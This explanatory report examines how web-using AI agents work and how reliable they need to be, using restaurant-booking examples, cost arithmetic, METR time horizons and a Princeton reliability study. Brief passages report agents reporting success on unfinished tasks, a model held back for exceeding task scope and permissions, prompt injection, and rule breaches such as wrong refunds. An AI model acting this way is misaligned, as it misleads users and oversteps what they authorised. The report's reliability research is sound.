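# Reliability and user trust in AI agents that act on the web

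## What a web-using agent does and how such agents reached the public

A web-using agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them, by clicking, typing and submitting forms, to complete a task that a user has set. It differs from a chatbot mainly in the consequences of its mistakes. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, the user can still check them, but if an agent books the wrong evening, the restaurant is already holding a table and the user has to cancel it. Companies began offering such agents to the general public in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 some of them ran around the clock, with access to a person's email and payment card. Whether to give an agent a particular task depends on its reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably it succeeds and how limited the harm is when it fails. The same agent can be reliable enough for some tasks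 but far too unreliable for others.

### The loop

Almost every web-using agent runs the same loop. A program captures the current state of a web page and sends it to a large language model, the kind of model that powers ChatGPT, along with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button, typing text or opening an address. The program performs the action in a browser, captures the page again and sends the new state to the model. OpenAI says that with its Computer-Using Agent, the model behind its first public web agent, the loop continues until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. A run is one attempt at a task, from the user's instruction until the loop stops.

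Since the model itself judges whether the task is finished, an agent can stop halfway and report success. The model also receives the page as a series of screenshots. If another diner takes the 7:30 table between a screenshot and the next click, the model is working from outdated information.

Agents differ in how they present a web page to the model, and the choice affects which mistakes the model makes. The simplest form is a screenshot. Vardanyan (2025) reports in *Building Browser Agents* that models handle large buttons well and small, crowded ones badly. He draws on a year of running a commercial agent at FillApp, the company he founded. The day cells in a typical date picker are only 24 pixels across, and in his October 2025 tests, OpenAI's Atlas browser frequently failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several minutes trying. Some developers print a number on each clickable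 element so that the model can answer "click 5" instead of working out coordinates, but on a dense page the labels overlap so much that the screenshot becomes useless.

The agent can instead read the page as text, but raw page code is usually too long. In Vardanyan's example, one form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines. Browsers also keep a shorter version of each page for screen readers, called the accessibility tree, which lists the role and label of every heading, button and text box. In the tree, the same field takes two short entries, and the model can act on it by reference number (type this text into element 39). The tree's quality depends on the site's markup, however, and many sites leave the buttons that open their date pickers unlabelled. The tree also does not always show which element lies on top, so an agent may click something behind an open pop-up.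 Some web applications, such as Google Sheets, draw their contents as a picture and expose few separate elements to list.

Vardanyan's agent combines the tree with occasional screenshots. He reports that it completed about 85% of WebGames, a set of 53 browser challenges, against roughly 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. Vardanyan is a founder evaluating his own product. The product also differs from the earlier agents in several other ways, so the gain does not show how much combining the tree with screenshots contributes.

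### One restaurant booking

Restaurant reservations are a common example of what web-using agents do, and The Indian Express lists them among the personal tasks that OpenAI's newest agents take on. Suppose a user writes, "Book a table for two at Rossi's on Friday at 7:30."

1. The agent opens the restaurant's site. The first capture shows a cookie notice with a "Reserve" button behind it. The model's first action closes the notice and its second presses the button.
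2. A date picker opens and the agent clicks Friday. A click that lands one cell to the right selects Saturday, and the site raises no error, because Saturday is a perfectly good date.
3. The site offers 7:00 and 8:45 but no 7:30. The user's instruction does not cover this. The model either takes the nearer time or stops to ask.
4. The form wants a name, a phone number and an email address, and the agent types them in. On most sites the user could still close the tab at this point and leave nothing behind. (A site may hold the table for a few minutes while the diner fills in the form, but the hold lapses by itself.)
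5. The agent presses "Confirm". This is the first step that is hard to undo. The restaurant takes the table off its list and sends a confirmation, and if it keeps card details against no-shows, a late cancellation may cost money. Reversing the step is now a new task, on the restaurant's terms.
6. The agent captures the next page and reports back. If that page loads slowly, the model has to work out whether the booking went through, since pressing the button again could produce a second one.

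Pressing "Confirm" is a consequential action, a step that changes something outside the agent's own workspace. An approval request is a pause in which the agent shows what it is about to do and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. The obvious place for one is just before that click, with the date, time and party size on screen, so the user can catch the Saturday mistake from step 2.

Not all developers put the pause there. OpenAI's examples of sensitive actions for its Computer-Using Agent are entering login details and responding to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to block bots. Google's auto browse, an agent in Chrome, needs the user's explicit approval for sign-ins, form-filling and purchases, according to *Chrome's New AI Can Shop and Log In for You* (Captain, 2026). A restaurant booking that is free and requires no account involves neither a login nor a payment, so a rule that covered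 only those two would let the agent complete it without checking with the user. A rule that also covered form-filling would pause the agent at step 4.

### Whose browser, and who is watching

The same loop can run in two quite different places. Auto browse works in the user's own Chrome, with the user's own accounts. It offers to log in to sites with passwords stored in Google's password manager, and it can fill in forms from a saved name, address and phone number. This makes the booking easier, because the restaurant site may already have the user's details. It also puts the user's email and bank accounts within the agent's reach. In a prompt injection attack, the agent mistakes text planted in a page for an instruction from the user, and how much the attacker can do depends on which accounts the agent can reach.

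Other agents run on a computer separate from the user's. OpenAI's Operator used a browser in the cloud, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* explains. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, lets the user log in to a site through a special browser view. Taking direct control like this, for instance to enter a password, is called a takeover. OpenAI's "dots", the agents it launched in September 2026, each run in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on the company's servers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* stresses that giving a dot a job does not give it access to what is on the user's laptop.

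That separation protects files and open tabs, but it protects accounts much less, because users then connect them to the agent. Dots can work through more than 4,000 apps, and Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* adds that users can also let a dot control their own PC. An agent in the cloud with access to someone's inbox can send the same wrong email as an agent in that person's browser. Knowing which accounts an agent can act through is therefore more useful than knowing where it runs, although the location still determines what the agent can reach before the user grants any access.

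With auto browse, the user can watch the steps in Chrome and pause, stop or take over at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promises that the agent will ask permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it at any time. A user who is watching has some chance of noticing when the agent selects the wrong day.

Some agents now work in the background, without the user watching. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that it can also repeat a task on a schedule or monitor for changes through the browser, and that the user decides in advance when it must ask for approval. Meta's Muse, a personal agent for consumers, keeps working after the user closes the app and makes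 unrequested suggestions. OpenAI's dots also look for work to do. Engadget repeats an example from OpenAI in which a tester's dot noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the user approved. OpenAI limits this unprompted research to read-only tools, so a dot in that mode cannot send messages or control a browser.

Whether an agent works supervised or in the background depends partly on the user. Someone can start auto browse and walk away, and someone else can open their dot's computer at any time and watch. But the designers of a product built for background work have to assume that nobody is watching. Unless the user catches a mistake when asked for approval, they may discover it only when they read the agent's report or when a restaurant calls to ask why their party hasn't arrived.

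### Out of the laboratories

The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities* traces OpenAI's work on computer use to projects of 2016 and 2017, before it released such agents as products. According to the article, developers now start with a large pretrained model that can already complete tasks at a basic level, which they did not have then, and train it further by trial and reward.

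WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, was a version of its GPT-3 model that searched and quoted web pages through a text-only browser to answer questions, but it did not carry out tasks for users. Anthropic's computer use, released in October 2024, gave its Claude models tools to click, type and navigate on a desktop or in a browser. Google followed in December 2024 with Project Mariner, a research prototype that worked inside Chrome. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders from its cloud browser. ChatGPT agent, which MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025) covered on 17 July 2025, combined Operator's ability to use websites with the report-writing of deep research, an earlier OpenAI tool.

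The next products were whole browsers with an agent built in. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI launched Atlas that October. OpenAI retired Atlas in 2026, according to the headline of Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. Google added auto browse to Chrome, by far the most-used browser, in January 2026, at first as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States.

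The personal agents arrived in September 2026. Meta announced Muse on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse has a free tier and can read email, book travel and pay with the user's card. OpenAI introduced dots for its more expensive plans on 29 September (*Introducing dots*) and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

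Less than five years passed between a model that looked things up and agents that act in a person's accounts while the person sleeps. These dates show when companies were willing to offer each capability, but not whether the agents did the work well.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A user's trust in an agent and the agent's trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Trust is the user's willingness to let the agent act without checking every step. A trustworthy agent does the task correctly, stays within what the user authorised, and does little damage when it goes wrong.

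Muse shows how quickly people will adopt an agent before there is much evidence about it. The Indian Express reports that Sensor Tower, a market-research firm, estimates Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, too short a time for outsiders to have built up much of a record. Downloads are a loose measure of trust, since someone can install Muse, ask it for a shopping list and never go near the payment settings. There was also bad news about agents in general during this period. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that, the day before dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model, which had fallen a little short of its standard for keeping within the scope of a task and the permissions given. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so this is not a finding about dots, but users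 would want to know whether an agent stays within scope before giving it access to their inbox.

Captain, by contrast, is cautious about auto browse even though he doesn't report that it failed at anything. He calls the technology impressive but uses it sparingly and would keep it away from financial accounts and large purchases. His caution rests on other flaws in Google's AI products and on the lack of a long public record, which he expects will take many months, perhaps a year, to build. Auto browse may be excellent at filling in forms, but it would still be reasonable for him to hold back until someone has shown that it is.

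Using an agent for a while does less to close the gap than one might expect. If an agent gets nine bookings in ten right and its failures are independent of one another, the chance that a new user's first five bookings all go well is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For an agent that gets 99 in 100 right, the chance is about 95%. Five clean bookings are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the better agent, and most users who stop checking the worse agent after five bookings will have seen nothing wrong. A few failures can also mislead people. The Indian Express notes that dots stumbled a few times in OpenAI's live demonstration, which may well have put some viewers off, but a handful of attempts is weak evidence of how often the agent fails.

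## Setting how reliable the agent must be for a given task

An agent that gets nine tasks in ten right is good enough for finding out which plumbers are free this week. If it lists the wrong one, the user finds out by calling and loses a few minutes. The same agent is a poor choice for buying a non-refundable plane ticket. Developers and users therefore have to set a separate required success rate for each kind of task, where the success rate is the share of runs that end with the task done correctly. That rate depends on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether anyone notices in time to try.

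### The break-even success rate

Suppose a correct result is worth $10 to the user and an error that nobody catches costs $200. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the user's average gain per run is 10p − 200(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 200/210, or about 95.2%. A 90% reliable agent would lose the user $11 per run on average. More generally, if a correct result is worth V and an error costs L, the agent breaks even when p = L/(V + L).

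The table keeps the value of a correct result at $10 and changes the task. The costs are only illustrative.

| Task | Can the user undo an error? | When would the user notice? | Cost of an error | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List plumbers who are free this week | Nothing to undo | On the first phone call | $5 | 33% |
| Book a free restaurant table | Yes, by cancelling | On reading the confirmation, or at the door | $20 | 67% |
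| Buy a non-refundable plane ticket | No | On reading the confirmation, or at the airport | $200 | 95.2% |
| Clear old files out of a shared folder | Only from a backup | Perhaps months later | $2,000 | 99.5% |

These thresholds compare using the agent with leaving the task undone. Someone who would otherwise buy the ticket themselves should require a higher success rate. If they make the same $200 mistake once in 100 purchases and value the effort saved at $5, the agent is the better choice only if it succeeds more than 96.6% of the time.

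Being able to undo an error helps little if the user doesn't notice the error. Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend. Cancelling is free and takes $5 worth of the user's time, but an unnoticed mistake costs the full $200. A user who spots nine in ten such mistakes loses $24.50 per mistake on average, and the agent breaks even at a 71% success rate. For a user who spots only two in ten, the average loss is $161 and the break-even rate rises to 94%, almost as high as it would be without free cancellation. An agent that works in the background may therefore need a much higher success rate than one whose user is watching, even for the same task.

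An agent can also give up and tell the user so, which usually costs very little. Whether the agent is worth using then depends on its ratio of costly errors to successes. At the prices above, it has to make fewer than one $200 error for every 20 successes. An agent that finishes 80% of its runs, gives up on 19% and buys the wrong ticket in 1% gains its user $6 a run. One that finishes 95% and buys the wrong ticket in 5% loses 50 cents a run, despite its higher success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of two file-management agents that are both 80% accurate. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

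### What a review is worth

Suppose someone checks each run before it takes effect, at a cost of $1, and catches 80% of the errors. If the errors caught cost nothing more, an error costs $40 on average instead of $200. The condition becomes 10p − 40(1 − p) − 1 > 0, and the threshold falls to 82%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the average cost is $140 and the threshold falls only to 94%, barely lower than with no review.

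A $1 review is worth its cost only if the agent errs often enough. The good reviewer saves $160 per error, so the review pays for itself as long as the agent errs more than once in 160 runs. For the bad reviewer, the agent must err more than once in 60 runs.

### When the loss has no obvious limit

The calculation so far needs a figure for the loss. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), which concerns agents working on an organisation's records, argues that the potential losses often appear unbounded. Benefits build up gradually over many successes, whereas the deletion of a production database is sudden and hard to reverse. The paper concludes that improving an agent's average performance does not increase adoption while a catastrophe remains plausible. That seems too strong for consumers, given how quickly people downloaded Meta's Muse.

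The paper's remedy, limiting the loss from a failure, is easier to defend. If an error on a $10 task could cost $50,000, the break-even success rate is 99.98%, and a tester would need about 15,000 consecutive error-free runs to be 95% confident that the agent exceeds it. If a card with a low limit caps the loss at $200, the break-even rate is back at 95.2%, and about 60 error-free runs would be enough. Capping the loss will usually be much easier than finding an agent that succeeds 99.98% of the time.

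The requirement also needs review whenever the agent becomes less reliable, for example because a site has changed its layout. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models the choice between automating a task and sending it to a person, assumes that a decline in reliability adds more to the expected cost of risky tasks than of safe ones. This assumption is plausible because the same rise in error rate, say from 2% to 4%, adds 40 cents per run to a task where an error costs $20 and $40 per run to one where an error costs $2,000. The risky tasks should therefore go back to the user first.

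### Errors over many steps

Most web tasks take many steps, so small error rates add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any one of them ruins the run. Over 40 steps, its success rate is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. To reach 95% overall, it would need to get each step right 0.95^(1/40) of the time, or about 99.87%, which means roughly one error in 780 steps instead of one in 100. This fits a remark by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

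The formula is useful as a warning, but it predicts success rates poorly because real errors are not independent. An agent that gets one step in 100 wrong averages 0.4 wrong steps per 40-step run. If one run in ten contains four wrong steps, say because the site has a date picker the agent cannot read, and the other nine contain none, the agent succeeds in 90% of runs rather than 67%, with the same error rate per step.

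There is good evidence that failures cluster by task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, attempted software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

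The mixed third still matters, and users may cause some of it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces unreliability on repeated tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, partly to ambiguous instructions and partly to agents behaving differently from run to run. In the restaurant example, an agent that finds no table at 7:30 might take 7:00 on one run and 8:45 on the next. That risk arises at one step, and more accurate clicking would not reduce it.

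Agents can also correct some of their errors. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that gets one step in 100 wrong but corrects 87% of those errors would complete a 40-step task about 95% of the time. On the web, though, the agent has to correct an error before it takes a consequential action, such as pressing "Confirm" on a booking.

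Long runs can also go worse than the formula predicts, because the error rate per step may rise as the run goes on. Rabanser and colleagues point to Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, whose behaviour deteriorated over long conversations until Microsoft limited their length.

### How a stricter bar shortens the tasks

METR's time horizons measure the trade-off between the length of a task and the success rate one can demand. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

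Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% cuts the length of task an agent can handle to about a fifth for GPT-5 and a quarter for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdko relayed in a forum post. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks could measure reliably. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

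When the break-even rate is 95%, even the 80% horizon overstates how long a task the agent can do reliably enough. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to look similar.

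Extending GPT-5's curve through its two known points gives a 95% horizon of a little under four minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. Even these estimates may be optimistic. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for the models. If so, cutting a task from 25 minutes to four makes a model hardly any more reliable, and GPT-5's true 95% horizon could be under two minutes.

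None of these lengths carries over directly to booking tables. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing", whereas a purchase usually is.

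The longest horizons are also very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR has since added harder tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizons given above predate that update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include more open-ended ones and that models remain weaker where judgment is needed. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

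Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than the benchmark's. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. That can hardly explain the whole difference between 16 minutes and the benchmark's 4 hours.

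An agent's success rate depends on the type of task too, not just its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. It also gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models. A time limit alone is therefore a crude way to decide which tasks to give an agent. Developers of web agents would do better to set the required reliability for each type of task and test each type separately.

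### Targets from aviation and industrial safety

Engineers in other fields have set numerical targets of this kind for decades. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For industrial equipment, the standard IEC 61508 defines Safety Integrity Levels, which demand lower failure rates where a dangerous failure would do more harm. They give the requirement for the strictest level, SIL 4, as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. (For equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard's band for SIL 4 runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, so their figure is its strict end.)

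An agent at the 95.2% threshold fails about once in 21 runs. That rate is much higher than the aviation target, but the aviation target covers only catastrophes and counts them per hour of flight, while the agent's rate counts every $200 mistake per run. On a $10 task, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would be the break-even point if an error cost about $1 million, and very few web tasks need to be that safe.

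Developers could set separate reliability targets for failures of different severity, as aviation does, because a single overall success rate hides the difference between them. Aircraft certification rules classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set a target probability for each, with the lowest targets for the worst failures. A developer could likewise let an agent book a restaurant for the wrong time in one run in 50 but require payments to the wrong person to be thousands of times rarer.

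The full method from classical engineering is harder to apply to AI agents. It defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that for AI agents nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure, which demands the agent will meet, or under what conditions the figure should hold. For example, it is unclear whether booking a table for 7:00 is a failure if the user asked for 7:30. A web agent may also encounter any site, and sites keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring agents' behaviour now, while the formal definitions are still being worked out. This is sensible, but a measured 95.2% then applies only to the sites and instructions in the test, and the agent may be well below break-even for a user with more difficult errands.

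### Assistance, automation and the capability objection

The Princeton group recommends that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A person reviews an assistant's output before it takes effect, which is how coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. When an agent works unattended, its output is the final action. In the group's example, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be tolerable as an assistant but is unsuitable for unattended work.

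With the $10 task and the $200 error, the 90% agent loses an average of $11 a run on its own. If a reviewer who costs $1 a run catches 80% of its errors, it gains $4. If the reviewer catches only 30%, it loses $6, so labeling the agent an assistant doesn't make it profitable. A user who approves everything without reading it catches no errors, which makes the agent autonomous in practice. The agent makes money only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of its errors, and whether real users do has to be measured.

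The recommendation should also take into account how much harm an error would do, along with the agent's degree of autonomy. An unattended agent that lists available plumbers every morning can be well worth having at 90% reliability. That rate would be alarming for an agent that deletes files, even with a fairly attentive reviewer.

One could argue that sufficiently capable models need no separate reliability targets, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. METR's figures lend this some support, since more capable models clearly do meet a stricter success threshold on longer tasks. The best 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes with GPT-5 to 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in less than a year, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

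Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds as accuracy approaches 100%, but reply that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true as new, harder benchmarks appear. Until accuracy is nearly perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safe they are to use. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time, and one always fails on the same recognisable tenth of sites. The user can handle those sites themselves and delegate the rest with little risk. If the other agent could fail on any site, the user has to review every run or accept the losses.

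The reply is convincing as long as errors remain expensive, even if models improve. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time still loses money on average on a $10 task if an uncaught error costs more than $990. As agents improve, people will probably also give them higher-stakes tasks, which require higher success rates.

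## Measuring whether the agent succeeds, and does so every time

Under the costs assumed earlier, an agent that buys non-refundable plane tickets has to succeed in more than 95.2% of runs to be worth using. To test whether an agent does, evaluators have to choose tasks, have the agent attempt them on live or copied websites, grade the results, repeat every task several times, and vary the task wording and the web pages. A careless choice at any of these steps can shift the measured success rate by more than the few percentage points that separate a useful agent from one that loses money.

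### Setting up a test

The test tasks should resemble the ones users will give the agent. Before the first run, the tester should decide what counts as success, including whether a 7:00 table at Rossi's passes when the user asked for 7:30. The tester should also count separately the runs in which the agent finds no table at 7:30 and asks the user what to do, since these are neither successes nor serious errors.

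Live websites give the most realistic test, but they change from week to week, and a tester can't have an agent confirm a restaurant booking 50 times without making 50 real reservations. On a copied or invented site, the agent can complete the purchase, and the tester can inspect the result and reset everything for the next run. But these sites contain only the difficulties their makers built into them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote the tasks for *StressWeb* first and then generated ten websites to support them, so every task has a working path from start to finish, which real sites don't guarantee.

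The most dependable way to grade a run is to check what it changed. Tau-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents rebook flights and issue refunds, compares the database after each run with the one a correct run would leave. Where there is no database to inspect, people can review a recording of the run, but this is slow. A second language model can review it more cheaply but makes mistakes of its own.

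### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on the same 100 tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any task on each run. Two common measures that distinguish them are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

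| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Pass@k suits work where failed attempts do no harm and someone can pick out a successful one, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. On the web, an agent that tries three times to make a reservation may end up with three reservations. Pass^k better reflects what a user needs from an agent that reorders groceries every week. The erratic agent has a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance of getting eight orders in a row right.

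Testers can estimate pass^k without running each task in separate batches of k. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes is C(c,k)/C(n,k). Testers then average this share over the tasks. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 2, the share is 28/45, or 62%.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. This gives 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The erratic agent scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, which is the lowest possible score for an agent with an average success rate of 80%. This minimum rises towards 1 as the average approaches 100%, so very accurate agents can't score badly on consistency.

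An agent that fails every time is also perfectly consistent, so outcome consistency means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public list of results, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds in 16.7% of runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent succeeds three times as often but has an outcome consistency of only 0.55.

Running each task only a few times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Over five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, partly because it would succeed in all five runs on a third of its tasks by luck.

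### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. From GAIA, they took 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The agent looks things up and reports a short answer that a program can match. From tau-bench, they took 26 airline tasks in which the agent changes a database through function calls, and they left out the other 24 because an earlier check had found errors in them. Since neither benchmark has an agent click through a booking site, the results are better evidence about the models that drive web agents than about finished products.

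Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words.
- A program made calls to tools fail with a probability of 20%, through timeouts, server errors and the like.
- The researchers renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times.

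After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o read the records and flag rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

**Consistency.** Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and this has improved little. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 34.7% accuracy and another with 71.5% both had an outcome consistency of 0.70. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. *Consistency on GAIA* suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

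The kind of task matters a great deal too. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it 79.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks, and 62.8% and 0.61 on the other. (These consistency scores also cover the steps taken and the computing resources used.)

These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones, because the preprint of the paper used an incorrect formula. It gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five counted the same as three in five. *New Paper*, the group's plain-language summary of the preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The tracker, which uses the corrected formula and includes newer models, gives scores from 0.55 to 0.87.

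**Robustness.** Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than breaking the tools did. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their usual success rate when the wording changed. Most of the leading models still performed well on tau-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. The paper attributes this difference to the tasks: a tau-bench agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a GAIA agent that misreads a question slightly may start an entirely different search.

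The authors conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully, but their test seems milder than the 20% fault rate implies. In their pseudocode, the program that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would then see an error in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls, and a website with temporary problems could easily fail more often than that.

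**Calibration and discrimination.** Calibration is the agreement between the confidence an agent states and how often it is right. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every run and succeeds in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a user decide which runs to check because it is the same for all of them. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates successes from failures. One measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

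Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, are much better calibrated than earlier ones, although overconfidence remained severe on tau-bench. Discrimination has not clearly improved on GAIA and has worsened in some of the newest models. It has reportedly improved on tau-bench, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had even a modest ability to pick out their own failures there. With most other models, setting aside the least confident runs worked no better than setting aside runs at random. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54. A user who checked only the least confident half of its runs would probably catch little more than half of its errors.

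The most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Agents on the tracker complied in 67% to 99% of tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on tau-bench. Serious violations were rare. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average would hide a catastrophe that happens once in 100 runs.

The paper's main finding is that reliability has improved only slightly in two years while accuracy has climbed steadily. That finding depends partly on the overall score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness has little room to improve, since even the tracker's least accurate agent scores 0.92 on it. Overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, so the best agent falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the worst. The lack of progress on consistency and discrimination is more convincing than the overall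 trend, and it matters more to a user who has to decide which runs to check.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The study used two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and a language model judged the rule violations. The researchers turned off randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed, so the same models could be less consistent in ordinary use. The study did not cover deliberate attacks. The 26 airline tasks are also a very small sample, in which each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

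### Why an agent fails at something it has done before

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested several possible causes of inconsistency on OSWorld. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten. So on roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded only some of the time.

An obvious possible cause of inconsistency is that language models normally choose each word partly by chance. The researchers removed this randomness from three smaller models and ran each task three times, with mixed results. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Removing randomness also doesn't prevent small differences in what the agent sees. Purely cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered the pass^3 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

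Unclear instructions mattered more. An OSWorld instruction can have several sensible readings when the grading script accepts only one. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the script required, without revealing how to do the task. They also tried keeping the original instructions and letting the agent retry up to five times after a failure. In one version the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other a simulated user explained what was wrong.

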